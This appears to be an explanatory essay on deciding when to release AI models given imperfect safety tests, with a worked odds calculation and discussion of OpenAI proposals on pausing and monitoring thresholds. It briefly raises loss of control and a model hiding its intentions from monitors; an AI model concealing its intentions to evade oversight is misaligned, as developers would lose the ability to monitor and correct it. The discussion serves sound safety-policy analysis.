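A developer can't postpone every decision until its tests are perfect. If it refuses to release a model, people may lose a useful product, and researchers may lose the chance to learn from careful, limited use. An imperfect test can still improve the decision if the developer knows roughly how much weight to give the result.

Under Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Suppose the odds are even before testing, an unsafe model fails 1% of tests, and an acceptable one fails 0.5%. After 520 clean tests, the odds that the model is unsafe are about 1 to 14, so the developer should not release it yet. The odds fall to 1 to 100 after 915 clean tests. If both failure rates were a hundred times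 lower, the developer would need about 92,000 clean tests to reach the same odds.

The developer has to choose the starting odds and decide how bad each kind of error would be, so the rule can't settle a disagreement about either. It does show why the same test result can justify releasing a harmless product but not a dangerous one.

The argument that decisions can't wait supports precautions better than it supports releases. Uuk and colleagues say that weak evidence of loss of control does not justify inaction, because the harm could be irreversible while the evidence can improve. They recommend steady investment in better tests rather than short-term alarm. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability as one reason to strengthen safeguards.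 Waiting for proof would have been unreasonable. But equally preliminary evidence that Astra was safe would not have justified removing safeguards, because wrongly removing them could do much more harm than wrongly strengthening them.

Developers also create some of the urgency by competing to release models first. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI said that pausing training and testing in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued for common standards so that companies could be cautious without falling behind. On November 30, it proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, which would make inconclusive tests a reason to wait.

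OpenAI suggested basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. It proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests to compare how advanced models are. Companies could measure perplexity the same way if they agreed on the text and scoring. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model hides its intentions or what it can do with tools, so companies would still need separate evidence that they could monitor the model.
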